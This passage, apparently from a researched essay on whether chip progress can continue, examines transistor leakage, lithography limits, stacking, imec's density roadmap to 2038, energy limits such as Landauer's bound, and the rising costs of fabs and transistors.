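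*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives figures that suggest how much the fins helped. (CMOS is the standard way of building logic, from pairs of complementary transistors.) A flat transistor leaked about 10 billionths of an ampere. At that rate, a chip with 80 billion transistors, as many as Nvidia's H100 processor has, would lose 520 watts to leakage alone when running at 0.65 volts. With the leakage the paper cites for a FinFET, the same chip would lose about 0.01 watts. The comparison probably overstates the fin's benefit, since designers can also reduce a transistor's leakage by making it slower, but even a hundredth of the improvement would have been enough to keep leakage from dominating.

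According to the tunnelling formula, a material with heavier electrons and a higher barrier would also reduce tunnelling, though this solution is more distant. Molybdenum disulphide and similar compounds have both properties and form sheets a few atoms thick. Wong and colleagues list three remaining problems: growing good films can take temperatures above 800°C, contacts with the metal wiring have too much resistance at low voltage, and one of the two transistor types that CMOS needs performs poorly.

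### Why the voltage stopped falling

The electrons in a warm transistor have a range of energies, and the number able to cross the barrier falls exponentially as the barrier rises. This sets a minimum for the subthreshold swing, the change in gate voltage needed to change the current tenfold. Awale, Klymenko and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-Thermionic Switching in a Negative-Capacitance Bandgap-Change Field-Effect Transistor*, give the formula for a conventional transistor:

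S = ln(10) × (kT/q) × (1 + Cₛ/Cᵢₙₛ).

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. The ratio of capacitances represents the gate's imperfect control of the channel. With perfect control the last bracket equals 1, and at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, S is 2.30 × 25.9 ≈ 60 millivolts. The leakage figures from Horowitz and colleagues, a hundredfold rise for 160 millivolts, correspond to a swing of 80 millivolts. Fins and nanosheets bring the swing closer to 60 millivolts but not below it.

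To reduce the current 100,000-fold, a transistor therefore needs at least 300 millivolts, plus more voltage to carry a strong current when it is on. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.2 volts for the first purpose and 0.3 volts for the second, compared with about 0.7 volts in today's chips. Since switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, lowering it to 0.5 volts would save about half the energy, but engineers could make that saving only once. In theory, logic can work at 36 millivolts, but the "on" current would then be only four times the "off" current, and Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the benefit.

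Cooling would help, because the swing is proportional to temperature. At 100 kelvin it falls to about 20 millivolts, though refrigeration uses energy. Salahuddin and Datta (2007), in *Use of negative capacitance to provide a sub-threshold slope*, proposed getting round the limit by replacing the gate's insulator with a ferroelectric, a material with a built-in electric polarisation that can reverse. In the right conditions, the ferroelectric amplifies the gate voltage, so that a 60-millivolt change in the channel requires less than 60 millivolts at the gate.

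Experimenters have since reported swings below 60 millivolts, but critics doubt that the effect can work robustly in ordinary channels. Awale and colleagues therefore simulated a different device, in which the amplified field opens and closes an energy gap in a double layer of graphene. The simulated device had a swing of 15 millivolts at room temperature, but its "on" current was only about 100 times its "off" current, far too little for a processor with billions of transistors. Nineteen years after the original proposal, nobody mass-produces a logic chip that avoids the limit in this way.

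### Wires and memory

Shrinking a wire raises its resistance, which delays signals. Halving its width and thickness quarters its cross-section, which quadruples the resistance of each millimetre. In very narrow copper wires, resistance rises further because electrons scatter off the surfaces and the boundaries between crystals. Copper also needs a lining to keep its atoms out of the surrounding insulator, and the lining conducts poorly and does not shrink in proportion.

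Chipmakers plan to replace copper with ruthenium in the finest wiring layers, because ruthenium's resistance rises less as wires get narrower. Wong and colleagues report that Samsung reduced the resistance of ruthenium wires with a cross-section of 300 square nanometres by 46 percent by lining up their crystals. Imec's roadmap places the change between the A14 and A10 nodes, around 2030.

New metals do much less to reduce the energy that wires use. A wire's capacitance per centimetre has stayed at about 2 picofarads since at least 2007, so sending a signal one millimetre takes about as much energy as it did then at the same voltage. According to Ho and colleagues, one 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5,000. At that rate, fetching a 16-bit number takes more than 500 times as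 much energy as using it once, which is why designers of AI chips try to use each number many times after fetching it.

Supplying power to transistors also poses a wiring problem. On most chips, power enters from the front and may pass through 15 or more layers of metal before it reaches the transistors. This route loses energy and takes up space that signals could use. Backside power delivery brings power in from underneath, which requires thinning the wafer drastically and aligning contacts on both faces. Intel already uses this method, while TSMC's version has been delayed to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*.

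Shrinking has slowed more for memory cells than for logic. Processors keep the data they need most in SRAM, which usually uses six transistors to store each bit. Wccftech notes that the area of SRAM regularly halved between 1998 and 2010. But TSMC's cell measured 0.021 square micrometres at both the 5 nm node and the version of the 3 nm node that most customers used. Designers had shrunk logic partly by using fewer fins per transistor, but the densest SRAM cells already had only one fin per transistor, so they couldn't shrink this way. SRAM cells also need well-matched transistors, and as transistors shrink, random differences between them matter more.

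TSMC's N2 node made SRAM slightly denser again, but moving SRAM to a separate layer of the chip may bring a larger gain. Under a plan that imec calls CMOS 2.0, a chip would be a stack of layers, with dense logic on the newest node and memory on a cheaper one.

### Printing finer patterns

The smallest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is given by

smallest line = k₁ × wavelength / NA.

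NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the mask and the light-sensitive coating, and can't fall below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a guide from the newsletter Always Be Curious, gives a resolution of 13 nm for today's EUV machines and 8 nm for the new High-NA type. Both figures imply a k₁ of about 0.32, which the table applies to all three generations of EUV optics, at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, or twice the line's width.

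| EUV machine | NA | Line at k₁ = 0.32 | Pitch | Pitch at k₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.33 | 13.1 nm | 26 nm | 20 nm |
| High-NA | 0.55 | 7.9 nm | 16 nm | 12 nm |
| Hyper-NA (proposed) | 0.75 | 5.8 nm | 12 nm | 9 nm |

The finest wires on imec's roadmap have a pitch of 22 nm at N2 and 12 to 16 nm at A3, in 2038. High-NA machines could therefore print all but the last of these in one exposure, and hyper-NA machines might print the last. Lithography also has room to improve k₁. The older DUV machines that Chinese fabs use print 38 nm lines with a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, which gives a k₁ of 0.27.

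The formula leaves out random variation in how many photons reach each feature. This variation is a bigger problem for EUV because each EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same dose of light contains a fourteenth as many photons. When few photons fall on a tiny feature, the variation can leave a gap in a wire or join it to its neighbour. A higher dose reduces these errors but slows the machine.

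Fabs can also print lines below the single-exposure limit by using more steps, as SMIC does. Engineers at imec used double patterning on a current EUV machine to make two layers of ruthenium wiring at a 16 nm pitch, with a yield above 80 percent. TSMC doesn't plan to use High-NA machines in production through 2029, partly because of their price. Limited resolution therefore raises the cost of small features before it prevents fabs from making them smaller.

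### Stacking transistors and chips

If transistors can't get much narrower, engineers can stack them. CMOS logic uses two types of transistor, n and p, which today sit side by side with a gap between them. A complementary FET, or CFET, puts one type on top of the other, which removes the gap. Intel's experiments with CFETs shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50 percent.

Stacked transistors (CFETs) are hard to make because the fab must build and connect the lower transistor without damaging the upper one. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, from September 2026, reports that a new way of contacting the lower transistors from the back increased their current fivefold and raised the share that worked from 45 to 85 percent. This is rapid progress, but 85 percent is still far too low for a processor, which needs billions of transistors. If each transistor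 independently has an 85 percent chance of working, a circuit of just 100 works about once in 11 million attempts.

Stacking also concentrates heat. An H100 produces up to 700 watts on 814 square millimetres of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimetre, more than ten times the heat per unit area of a kitchen hotplate. Two layers of equally active transistors would produce twice that, and some of the heat would have to pass through a second layer to escape. Designers can respond with better cooling, slower clocks or circuits that stay switched off most of the time (dark silicon).

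Shrinking transistors without stacking anything can also raise heat per area. TSMC expects its A14 node to fit over 20 percent more logic than N2 into the same area and to use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed. A designer who takes the whole power saving gets 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times as much heat per area as N2. If the designer instead takes the 15 percent speed gain TSMC offers at the same power, heat per area rises by about 20 percent.

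Shrinking transistors used to make them faster, but CFETs will not necessarily be faster. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes simulations of a small test circuit at the A7, A5 and A3 nodes. The aim was only to keep the circuit as fast as on N2 without letting the heat per area rise too far, and each node needed further changes to the transistor to achieve this.

Companies can also join whole chips together in one package. TSMC (2026) measures its packages in reticles, a reticle being the largest area that a standard lithography machine can expose at once, roughly 850 square millimetres. It now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 for 2028, with about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory. That is 2.5 times the area, compared with a 20 percent gain from a new node. But each square millimetre of silicon costs as much as before, so a bigger package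 adds transistors without making them cheaper.

### The roadmap to 2038

Imec's 2026 roadmap is the most detailed public forecast of chip density. For each node, it gives the contact pitch (the distance between neighbouring gates) and the cell height (the height of a standard cell, the ready-made block from which designers build logic). Cell height equals the number of wiring tracks that cross the cell times the pitch of the wires. At N2, this is 6 tracks × 22 nm = 132 nm. The table uses the dimensions and dates in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. It lists N2 under 2025 because TSMC began volume production that year.

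| Node | Year | Contact pitch | Cell height | Tracks | Pitch × height | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6 | 6,336 nm² | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5.5 | 5,175 nm² | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 5.5 | 4,116 nm² | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 4.5 | 3,360 nm² | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 4 | 2,688 nm² | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3 | 1,950 nm² | 3.2 |

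An increase of 3.2 times over 13 years is 1.7 doublings, or one every 7.6 years, which is about 9.5 percent growth a year. At Moore's pace of one doubling every two years, density would rise 90-fold in the same period. The contact pitch falls by less than a fifth, and most of the gain comes from shorter cells. Ho and colleagues cite a separate 2022 industry roadmap that also projects the contact pitch falling only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037.

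TSMC's own plans look slower still. Its A13 node, due in 2029, saves 6 percent of area compared with A14. If A14 is 20 percent denser than N2, density rises by about 28 percent in four years, which implies a doubling time of about 11 years. The actual doubling time may be shorter, since the 20 percent figure is a minimum and A13 is a minor update between two larger ones.

Pitch times height is only a proxy for density. Real cells vary in width, wiring leaves some of the area unused, and the product does not measure SRAM density or account for stacked chips. If a chip in 2038 had two layers of A3 logic, it would hold about 6.5 times as many transistors per unit of footprint as N2, a doubling every 4.8 years. It would also use twice as much processed silicon, so the second layer would do little to reduce the cost of each transistor.

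The dates may slip as well. An earlier version of the roadmap, in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, ended with the A2 node in 2036. The 2026 version puts A2 in about 2041, a five-year delay that arose within a few years and without any ban. A government that banned chip research around 2030 would be stopping a trend that was already slow, and the effect on density would take years to become noticeable.

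### How much energy must a computation use?

Far below the limits of silicon lies one that applies to any computer that erases information. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least

kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

of heat at room temperature. Before the erasure, the memory could have been in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one known state. The memory's entropy has fallen, and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must gain at least as much. Ordinary logic erases constantly. When an AND gate outputs 0, nobody can tell from the output which of three possible inputs produced it.

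Experimenters have measured heat close to this minimum for single bits, but chips operate far above it. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, puts the energy of a CMOS switch at about a million times the bound, while *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of a thousand to a million. A 16-bit operation on an H100 takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 240 million times the bound, because it involves many transistors and long wires. *Photons = Tokens* also says that AI hardware is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. That figure is misleading as a measure of the hardware, since it includes the roughly 10¹² operations that a model performs to produce one word or part of a word.

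Conventional chips will stop improving long before they reach Landauer's bound, because a switch that used so little energy would flip at random from heat. The Epoch AI study by Ho and colleagues estimates where they might stop. It divides the energy of one 4-bit operation between switching transistors and charging wires:

energy = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Q is the energy of one switch, N is the number of switches (and also of wires charged), C is a wire's capacitance per metre, L is its length, and V is the voltage. Each quantity has a wide range, and the middle values on a logarithmic scale are Q = 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, N = 300, C = 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ farads per metre, L = 49 nm and V = 0.245 volts. With these values, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so perfecting the transistors without improving the wires would save only about half the energy.

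Ho and colleagues sampled the full ranges of their inputs and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. If a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, as they assumed, that is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has for graphics processors, a 200-fold gain would take until about 2043.

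The 16-fold assumption matters a great deal. At about 1,400 watts, Nvidia's B300 performs roughly 9.6 × 10¹² 4-bit operations per joule. In a direct 4-bit comparison, the ceiling is almost 500 times higher, even though the B300 is newer and more efficient than the H100. Real chips evidently save less energy from low precision than assumed, and some of the supposed headroom may be overhead that designers can't remove.

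Other estimates of the headroom are much smaller. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) concluded that conventional CMOS was only about ten times away from its limit. That figure covers the energy of individual devices, while Ho and colleagues also count gains from leaner circuits and shorter wires, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor at around 100 femtojoules per operation. The B300 already uses about 104 femtojoules per operation in 4-bit arithmetic, so that floor either applies only to higher precision or is too high.

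Even the central estimate would allow far more computation than anyone does now. Ho and colleagues calculate that, at this limit, the energy the world used in 2021 could power 10³⁵ 16-bit operations, about ten billion times as many as it took to train GPT-4. Such a project would become too expensive long before it reached the physical limit.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, which a computer can in principle avoid. In reversible logic, each step keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. After copying out the answer, the machine can run the steps backwards and recover most of the energy. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold within the current approach and about a million-fold if they came close to Landauer's bound, and that reversible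 computing could go further.

The practical benefit would start much sooner. An ordinary gate connects a wire to the full supply voltage at once and loses ½CV² as heat, however slowly or quickly the wire charges. An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually, so that only a small voltage drives the current at any moment. Thornton gives the loss as

(RC/T) × CV²,

where R is the resistance of the path, C is the capacitance it charges and T is now the duration of the ramp. If the ramp lasts ten times as long as RC, the loss is 0.1 CV², a fifth of the usual amount, and the rest of the charge flows back to the power supply. But the circuit can recover the charge only if it can undo the computation. If it erases a bit, it loses energy on the scale of CV², about a million times Landauer's minimum. For today's engineers, that is the main reason to make adiabatic logic reversible.

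The biggest drawback of these circuits is their low speed. Transistors also leak for as long as the ramp lasts, so beyond a certain point slowing down wastes more energy than it saves. Most designs need about twice as many devices, and a power supply that produces several precisely timed ramps and recycles energy efficiently. Thornton expects such circuits to suit repetitive calculations rather than general-purpose processors. AI involves plenty of repetitive calculation, but if each chip runs at a tenth of the speed, it takes ten to do the work of one, so they have to be very cheap. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity in five years, so buying nine more would have cost about $270,000 and saved less than $3,000.

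About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS test chips, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). One of the latest, Ice River from the London company Vaire Computing, combines reversible logic and an energy-recycling power supply on one chip. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30 percent less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports. TSMC promises about the same saving from one new node, so the result matters mainly as evidence that the method works.

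### Predictions of the end

People have predicted a physical end to chip progress for decades. In the 1980s, many engineers expected light to become useless for printing features much smaller than a micrometre (1,000 nm). Shorter wavelengths, better lenses and multi-patterning made it possible to print far smaller features with light.

Leakage looked like a better reason to expect Moore's Law to end. Ho and colleagues recount that leakage grew from about 0.01 percent of the power used for switching, when features were 1,000 nm, to about 10 percent at 100 nm. In the early 2000s the industry's own roadmap predicted that leakage would dominate power use by the end of the decade. But in a 2014 measurement, leakage accounted for less than 2 percent of a processor's energy. The forecasters had extrapolated from flat transistors with silicon dioxide insulators, and by then the industry had changed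 both the shape and the insulator.

In 2023 the magazine Asterisk predicted that transistors would probably stop shrinking within a decade, for two independent reasons. The first was that heat would make gates switch at random if they were shorter than 4 or 5 nm, a length the industry would probably reach by 2030. The second was that lithography would reach its limit around 2029. The heat limit may be real, but the date was wrong. Gates are still more than twice that long and have almost stopped getting shorter, while transistor density keeps rising for other reasons. High-NA lithography machines are now working, and double patterning can print even finer features.

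The same article described a third limit, the speed at which processors can read their memory. It predicted that if this speed kept growing slowly, the computing power that one training run could use would at most triple by 2030, and GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. It also noted that better memory and algorithms could change this outcome, and they have. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by then companies had trained models with more than ten times the computation of GPT-4. Total reading speed also grows with the size of a cluster, because each added processor brings its own memory.

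Some warnings were right, however. Dennard and colleagues warned in 1974 that switching would not get steeper as transistors shrank. That limit depends on the temperature of the electrons, which no new transistor shape has changed. The failed predictions mostly assumed that engineers would keep a particular design, which they later changed.

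## When does a better chip stop being worth making?

A chipmaker can know how to make smaller transistors and still decide not to, because customers would not pay enough to cover the cost of the factory. The decision depends largely on a simple division:

cost per transistor = cost of a finished wafer ÷ working transistors on the wafer.

For decades, each new node made wafers somewhat more expensive but roughly doubled the number of transistors on them, so each transistor got cheaper. Suppose instead that a new node raises the cost of a wafer by 50 percent and the density by 23 percent. If the yield stays the same, each transistor costs 22 percent more (1.50/1.23 ≈ 1.22). New processes also tend to start with more defects. If the yield also falls from 80 to 70 percent, the increase is 39 percent.

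According to the analyst Dan Hutcheson in *Moore's Law broken?*, Moore's rule of thumb in the 1990s was that the law would fail if the cost of a given area of chip rose by more than 30 percent. When density doubles, a 30 percent rise still leaves each transistor 35 percent cheaper. Hutcheson points out that density gains have become small enough for ordinary inflation to cancel them. Inflation of 4 percent a year raises prices by 8.2 percent in two years, which outweighs a 7 percent gain in density even if the process gets no more complicated.

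### Have transistors stopped getting cheaper?

Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip-technology company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28 nm node, which TSMC introduced in 2011. Google's Milind Shah came to the same conclusion at an industry conference in 2023. His chart, described in Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, shows the cost of 100 million transistors staying flat or even rising after 28 nm. Each generation used to cut the cost per transistor by about 30%. If that trend had lasted for five more generations, to 3 nm, a transistor would have cost about a sixth as much as at 28 nm.

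Intel disagreed at the time. *Moore's Law* (Holt, 2016), the company's case for continued scaling, splits the cost per transistor into the cost per area and the area per transistor. Intel's cost per area was rising faster than before, but its transistors were also shrinking faster, so the cost per transistor was still falling on the historical trend.

Outsiders could not check either claim, because chipmakers keep their wafer costs secret. According to Cadence, which makes chip-design software, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM warned that all the graphs of rising costs came from a single model-based report by the consultancy IBS. Shah's chart seems to be better evidence, since Google buys chips in large quantities. But a customer sees prices, which include the manufacturer's profit, so TSMC's own costs may have fallen more than Google's.

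Intel's claim left out the time between nodes. According to *Double, double, toil and trouble*, Cross's survey for The Economist, by 2016 Intel's 14 nm chips had arrived nearly a year late and its 10 nm chips had been delayed to 2017. Intel did not ship 10 nm chips in large numbers until 2019. Costs fall much more slowly when a big reduction comes every four or five years instead of every two.

The newest estimates show the cost per transistor rising. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) models the cost of making a large AI chip at TSMC and estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 on the N5 node and about $11 on A16, three generations later, an increase of about 27 percent per generation. Bajarin is more confident that costs are rising than about the exact level, and the A16 figure could be from the high single digits to the low teens. Small chips probably cost less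 per transistor, because a smaller share of them contain a defect. New Electronics' *The economics of chip manufacture on advanced technologies* puts the most economical size at 100 to 150 square millimetres, far below the 800 or so of a big AI processor.

If Bajarin's model is right, Moore's Law in its original sense has already stopped for large AI chips, because the newest node no longer has the cheapest transistors. Density is still rising, but buyers now have to value the speed and energy savings enough to pay extra for them.

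### Rock's law

The price of a fab has risen much faster than inflation. Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, observed that the cost of chipmaking tools doubled about every four years, and the same claim about whole fabs became known as Rock's law, or Moore's second law. The table compares actual costs with those predicted by Rock's law, starting from $1.5 billion in 1998. The costs are not adjusted for inflation. Those up to 2012 come from *Slowing Moore's Law*, the 2016 figure from Cross and the last two from Bajarin.

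| Year | Fab | Cost | Rock's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Typical leading fab | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2004 | Typical leading fab | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 2007 | Intel's Fab 32 | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| 2012 | TSMC's Fab 15 | $9.3 billion | $17 billion |
| 2016 | Leading microprocessor fab | $7 billion | $34 billion |
| 2020 | N5, 50,000 wafers a month | $16 billion | $68 billion |
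| 2026 | N2, 50,000 wafers a month | $28–30 billion | $192 billion |

The fabs differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but costs have clearly grown more slowly than Rock's law predicted. Costs have doubled about every six and a half years, or every eight or nine after inflation.

Fabs cost less than Rock's law predicted partly because their tools became more productive, according to a 2003 article quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*. Rock's law implied a $10 billion fab by 2003, but the research firm VLSI Research put the actual cost at about $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s. Over roughly a decade, a fab's output had risen from 20 wafers an hour to between 40 and 50. The article adds that a $100 billion fab would be a good investment if it made transistors cheaply enough to undercut a $10 billion one.

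That argument works only if the fab is busy. Suppose a company spreads the cost of a fab over five years, during which it could process three million wafers. The construction cost per wafer is about $5,300 for an N5 fab and $9,700 for an N2 fab. If customers order only half as many wafers, the N2 figure rises to about $19,300. An expensive fab is therefore a large bet on future demand, and companies sometimes halt construction. Intel stopped work on its Fab 42 in Arizona in January 2014 after spending about $1 billion. It resumed in 2017 when it expected to need the capacity, whereas a legal ban would not end just because demand returned.

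Rising costs have also driven companies out. Only five were left at 22 or 20 nm, and by 2026 there were three at the leading edge (Chen, 2026, *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*). Robert Colwell, then a director at the American defence research agency DARPA, argued in Scientific American's *End of Moore's Law* (2013) that if a company as big as Intel stopped investing, the toolmakers would stop too, and that alone would end Moore's Law. He expected it to end at the 7 or 5 nm node, between 2020 and 2022.

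Colwell's scenario had a partial test in 2018, when GlobalFoundries, one of the last companies at the leading edge, gave up its 7 nm process. Toolmakers kept investing because TSMC took over much of the business and bought the machines instead. But Colwell was thinking of a larger company, and with only three companies left at the leading edge, another departure would matter more.

### How much of the world economy can a fab cost?

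Fab costs cannot grow faster than the world economy forever. Rupp and Selberherr (2010), in *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law*, suggested that economic growth might hold chips back before physics did, much as Moore had seen the gains from "cleverness" run out in 1975. Their 2011 paper with the same title models this by letting the cost of a fab rise until it reaches a fixed share of world output. After that, fab costs can rise only as fast as the economy grows, so transistor counts grow more slowly too. The slowdown begins in 2015 if the cap is 0.01 percent of world output, and around 2025 if it is 0.03 percent.

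Tripling the cap adds only about a decade. Costs that double every four years grow by 19 percent a year. If world output grows by 5 percent a year in current dollars, one fab's share of it grows by about 13 percent a year and triples in about nine years.

World output was roughly $75 trillion in 2015, so the lower cap was about $7.5 billion, close to the $7 billion that Cross reports for a leading fab. Companies soon built fabs that cost far more, so the cap cannot be the reason Intel's progress slowed around 2015. A $29 billion fab costs 0.024 percent of current world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

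Fab costs have not yet reached the higher cap, which would be about $36 billion today. If they keep doubling every six and a half years, they will reach it around 2030. Density growth has already slowed, which suggests that physics and the cost per transistor mattered before the size of the world economy did. Fab costs could not follow Rock's law for long, as the model predicted, but there is no economic reason to set the cap at exactly 0.01 or 0.03 percent. The real limit is how much buyers will spend, which can change quickly.

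In Evertiq's *Is Moore's Law becoming academic?* (2009), the research firm iSuppli mistakenly predicted that below about 20 nm, manufacturers could no longer recover the cost of their tools from volume production. Manufacturers have since introduced half a dozen smaller nodes.

### A better machine that TSMC didn't want yet

High-NA lithography machines print finer lines than standard EUV machines, and they are the current test of how much chipmakers will pay for smaller features. Each one costs about $400 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. ASML earned $4.59 billion from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, or about $270 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*.

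The new machines are also slower. They process about 175 wafers an hour, while DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor*, a Turkish report, gives 230 for the current standard model. If both kinds last equally long, a High-NA exposure costs

(400/270) × (230/175) ≈ 1.9

times as much as a standard one. A fab would therefore roughly break even on machine time if one High-NA exposure replaced two standard ones, and it would save the coating and etching between them.

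Large chips are a harder case because High-NA optics expose only half the usual area at once. A fab must print a big AI processor in two halves and stitch them together, which cuts output to about 125 wafers an hour, according to Shilov (2026) in *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML*, and raises the ratio to 2.7. The machine is therefore least useful for big AI processors, whose buyers have the most money to spend on advanced chips.

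Chipmakers have made different choices about High-NA machines. Intel has run more than a million wafers through them, about three-quarters of the world total, according to Amir's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* (2026). It has used the machines for some of its laptop processors and plans to use them for its 14A node in 2028. Engadget's *Samsung and TSMC hope AMSL's new machines will help* reports that Samsung intends to start with memory chips in 2028.

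TSMC held off on adopting High-NA machines. It bought a few for research, but in April 2026 its executive Kevin Zhang said they were too expensive for profitable mass production, according to IO+'s *Pressure on ASML share price due to postponement of TSMC order* (2026). Zhang had already explained that TSMC could reach its A14 node with standard machines and about as many processing steps as before. High-NA could have raised costs as much as 2.5-fold, according to Zuhair's *TSMC Is Reportedly Skipping High-NA EUV For The A14 (1.4nm) Process*.

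In September, ASML and TSMC (2026) announced that TSMC would start using High-NA in volume production in 2030. They also want the industry to switch to masks twice as long, so that big chips no longer need stitching. They aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. ASML's technology chief told Reuters that the larger masks could raise productivity by 40 percent. That is about the difference between 125 and 175 wafers an hour, so most of the gain would come from avoiding the slowdown caused by stitching.

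Waiting also has risks. Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months* (2026) reports that about a decade ago Intel kept its older DUV machines while TSMC moved to EUV, and Intel lost customer after customer. TSMC may be repeating that mistake, although it can watch Intel work out the problems first. Either way, the high price has delayed the largest chipmaker's adoption of the new machines by several years without stopping its progress. TSMC's engineers can keep studying the machines in the meantime, which a research ban would forbid.

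### More researchers for the same progress

The cost of research has risen along with the cost of fabs. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth in transistor density with the research effort behind it. The paper calculates an effective number of researchers by dividing chip companies' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Density grew by about 35 percent a year from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end this took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Each researcher's productivity had therefore halved about every ten years.

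The exact figure depends on what counts as research on Moore's Law, since chip companies also spend their research budgets on new designs and software. Competitors also duplicate some of each other's work. But an 18-fold increase is large enough that research productivity fell even allowing for such errors, and the decline has probably continued. The imec roadmap projects that density will grow by only about 9.5 percent a year. That would mean a further fall in productivity of almost three-quarters, even if the industry employed no more researchers than in 2014. Wong and colleagues write that massive research efforts now yield small incremental gains.

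AI might reverse the decline by doing much of the research. Chip design is the easiest place to start, because engineers do it on computers and can test most of the results there. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) that a Google AI system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that had taken engineers months. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that older software often did better. AI systems have improved so much since then that neither paper is a good guide to what they can do for designers now.

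Cheaper design would make new nodes more economical even if it did not improve the transistors. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a 2012 estimate that a complex 14 nm chip would cost $200 million to $500 million to design. That adds $200 to $500 to the cost of each chip if a company sells a million, but only $2 to $5 if it sells 100 million. Expensive nodes have therefore suited products that sell in huge numbers or at very high prices. If AI cut design costs by 90%, many products with lower sales could use the newest nodes and help pay for the fabs.

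It is harder for AI to speed up manufacturing research, because engineers must wait for wafers. Suppose a team spends one month planning an experiment and three months running it, about as long as TSMC needs to make and package a chip. An AI that planned instantly would shorten the cycle from four months to three, allowing only a third more experiments a year. To do much better, the AI would have to choose better experiments or simulate the process accurately enough for the team to skip most of them. That seems possible, since simulation is already important in chipmaking, but nobody has shown that AI can reverse a decline as large as the one Bloom and colleagues found. If it can, the industry might be able to afford nodes that now look too expensive to develop.

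### Why AI companies pay for expensive transistors

AI companies, the most important buyers for new nodes, no longer care much about the cost of a transistor. They judge chips by other measures, such as how much text a model can produce per dollar of equipment or per watt. Bajarin argues that without AI, rising costs might have forced a long pause at the leading edge, or at least a drastic slowdown.

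Bajarin's figures show why a higher cost per transistor is affordable for AI processors. At $5.40 per billion transistors, the 336 billion in Nvidia's Rubin would cost about $1,800 to make, and at $11 about $3,700. The extra $1,900 is about 6 percent of the roughly $31,000 that companies pay for an AI processor. The same increase would add about $110 to the cost of a phone chip with 20 billion transistors, which would be hard to recover on a mid-priced phone.

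If electricity limits how much work a data centre can do, chips that use 30 percent less power for the same work let it do 43 percent more. That extra work can easily be worth $1,900 a chip to the buyer.

AI demand has made the chip industry expand faster than its suppliers can manage. ASML plans to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, but it expects orders to exceed what it can build in 2027 and 2028. Some customers already want to reserve machines for 2030. Bajarin expects chipmakers to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on equipment this year, and notes that some estimates exceed $170 billion.

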